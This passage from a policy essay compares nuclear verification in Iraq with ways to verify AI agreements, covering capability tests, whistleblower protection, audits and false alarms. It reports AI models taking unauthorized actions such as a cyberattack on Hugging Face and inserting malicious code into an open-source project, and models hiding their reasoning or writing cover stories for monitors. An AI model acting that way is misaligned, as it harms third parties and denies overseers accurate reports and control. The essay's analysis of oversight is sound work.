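AI companies disclose some of this themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in an August 2026 risk report. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called the improvement noticeable, but smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

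Accidents can reveal unreleased models too. Fortune (2026) reports that models in internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A regulator can hardly rely on such accidents, since its job is to prevent them.

A company might have stronger reasons for secrecy if AI began to automate AI research and progress suddenly accelerated. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could hide this. Secrecy could be difficult because the company might need customers' interactions to train its models, foreign intelligence agencies might find out, and leaks become more likely as more people know. Mills's article shows that employees do talk, but the public learned from it only that stronger models exist, not what they can do.

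California's SB 53 addresses part of the problem by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The developers do these assessments themselves, so the state is in much the same position as the IAEA would have been if it had received Iraq's reports without inspecting anything.

### Remedies that might carry over

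#### Testing what a model can do

Environmental sampling detects enriched uranium regardless of which machine produced it. The closest equivalent for AI is a capability test, which measures what a model can do however its developer trained it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In one case a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

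Test results can also trigger restrictions without reference to compute. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company later said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber abilities at first. But OpenAI set that threshold itself and decided what to do when the model reached it.

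Capability tests have two weaknesses that uranium sampling does not. A tester needs access to the model, whereas uranium dust can escape from a building and stick to equipment that leaves it. A model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Baker likewise sees "no obvious analogues" in AI for the particles that centrifuges scatter.

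Scher suggests that tests could still help uncover hidden research by identifying models that are better than their declared training can explain. Suppose a company declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but the model performs like others trained with 10²⁶. The company might have found a better algorithm, copied a stronger model or used chips that it did not declare. It might also have only kept up with the field, since estimates of normal progress vary so widely. Inspectors would have a reason to ask questions, but they could not tell from the test alone which explanation was right.

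#### Protecting people who speak out

An engineer who fled Iraq identified the calutrons when satellites had not, and employees of AI companies could similarly reveal violations of an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale AI work. Three rely on equipment in or around the chips and still need substantial research. Governments could use the other three much sooner: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It is unclear how well these three would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

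A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if many people know of it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 50 percent for a project with 7,000 people but only 1 percent for a project with 100. The 50 percent figure may be too high, since Iraq's program employed thousands and no insider is known to have exposed the calutrons before the war. A secret algorithm project could be small from the start, and Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research.

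Scher recommends rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another suggestion is asylum for whistleblowers and their families. SB 53 already forbids retaliation against some employees who report serious dangers, but it mainly protects those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks.

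Legal protection also doesn't cover everything an employee may lose. Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public about AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had worked there for four months and needed six to keep any shares. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so he was warning about future pressure rather than exposing a hidden project.

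#### The right to inspect

The AI counterpart of a special inspection is an audit that a company cannot refuse. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and it may not cover models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

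A strong inspection right is of little use if nobody invokes it, as with the IAEA's right to special inspections before 1991. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one.

The inspections that exposed the calutrons are an even less realistic template for AI. In *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, Duelfer describes them as coercive disarmament rather than arms control, because Iraq had to accept them after losing a war. An AI company can challenge an audit in court, and a powerful country can decline to sign a treaty. Inspectors would also have less time to act, because copying or deleting a model is much easier than moving 50-ton magnets.

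### The risk of false alarms

After 1991 a government might reasonably have decided to watch every route to a bomb. But each additional kind of monitoring can also produce false alarms. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check for forbidden AI research. Suppose a government uses all of them on a country that is obeying the rules, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

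1 − 0.98²⁸ ≈ 43 percent

If the government acts only when two methods raise an alarm in the same year, this falls to about 11 percent. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, recommends this kind of cross-checking. The IAEA compares a country's declarations with inspectors' findings and information from other sources, and Krawec thinks AI monitors could similarly compare companies' disclosures, public sources and outside checks.

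A government that always waits for a second warning to confirm the first will sometimes ignore a correct one. Cross-checking also fails if the warnings are not independent. In 2002 the aluminium tubes and the reports about uranium from Niger seemed to support each other, but they were not independent, because analysts who already presumed that Iraq had a program were inclined to believe both.

Ambiguous evidence of this kind would be common in AI. A large power supply might belong to an ordinary data centre, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some remote sensing methods may not distinguish data centres from other underground construction. A surprisingly good Chinese model might suggest smuggled chips to an analyst who expects smuggling, but better algorithms or distillation could also explain it. AI analysts should look as hard for evidence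 of an innocent explanation as for evidence of a violation. The CIA failed to do this with the tubes.

Even with better monitoring, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, where opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it cannot work. Demands for more certainty would lead to more intrusive inspections, which would make the inspected country more afraid of spying and less willing to give access.
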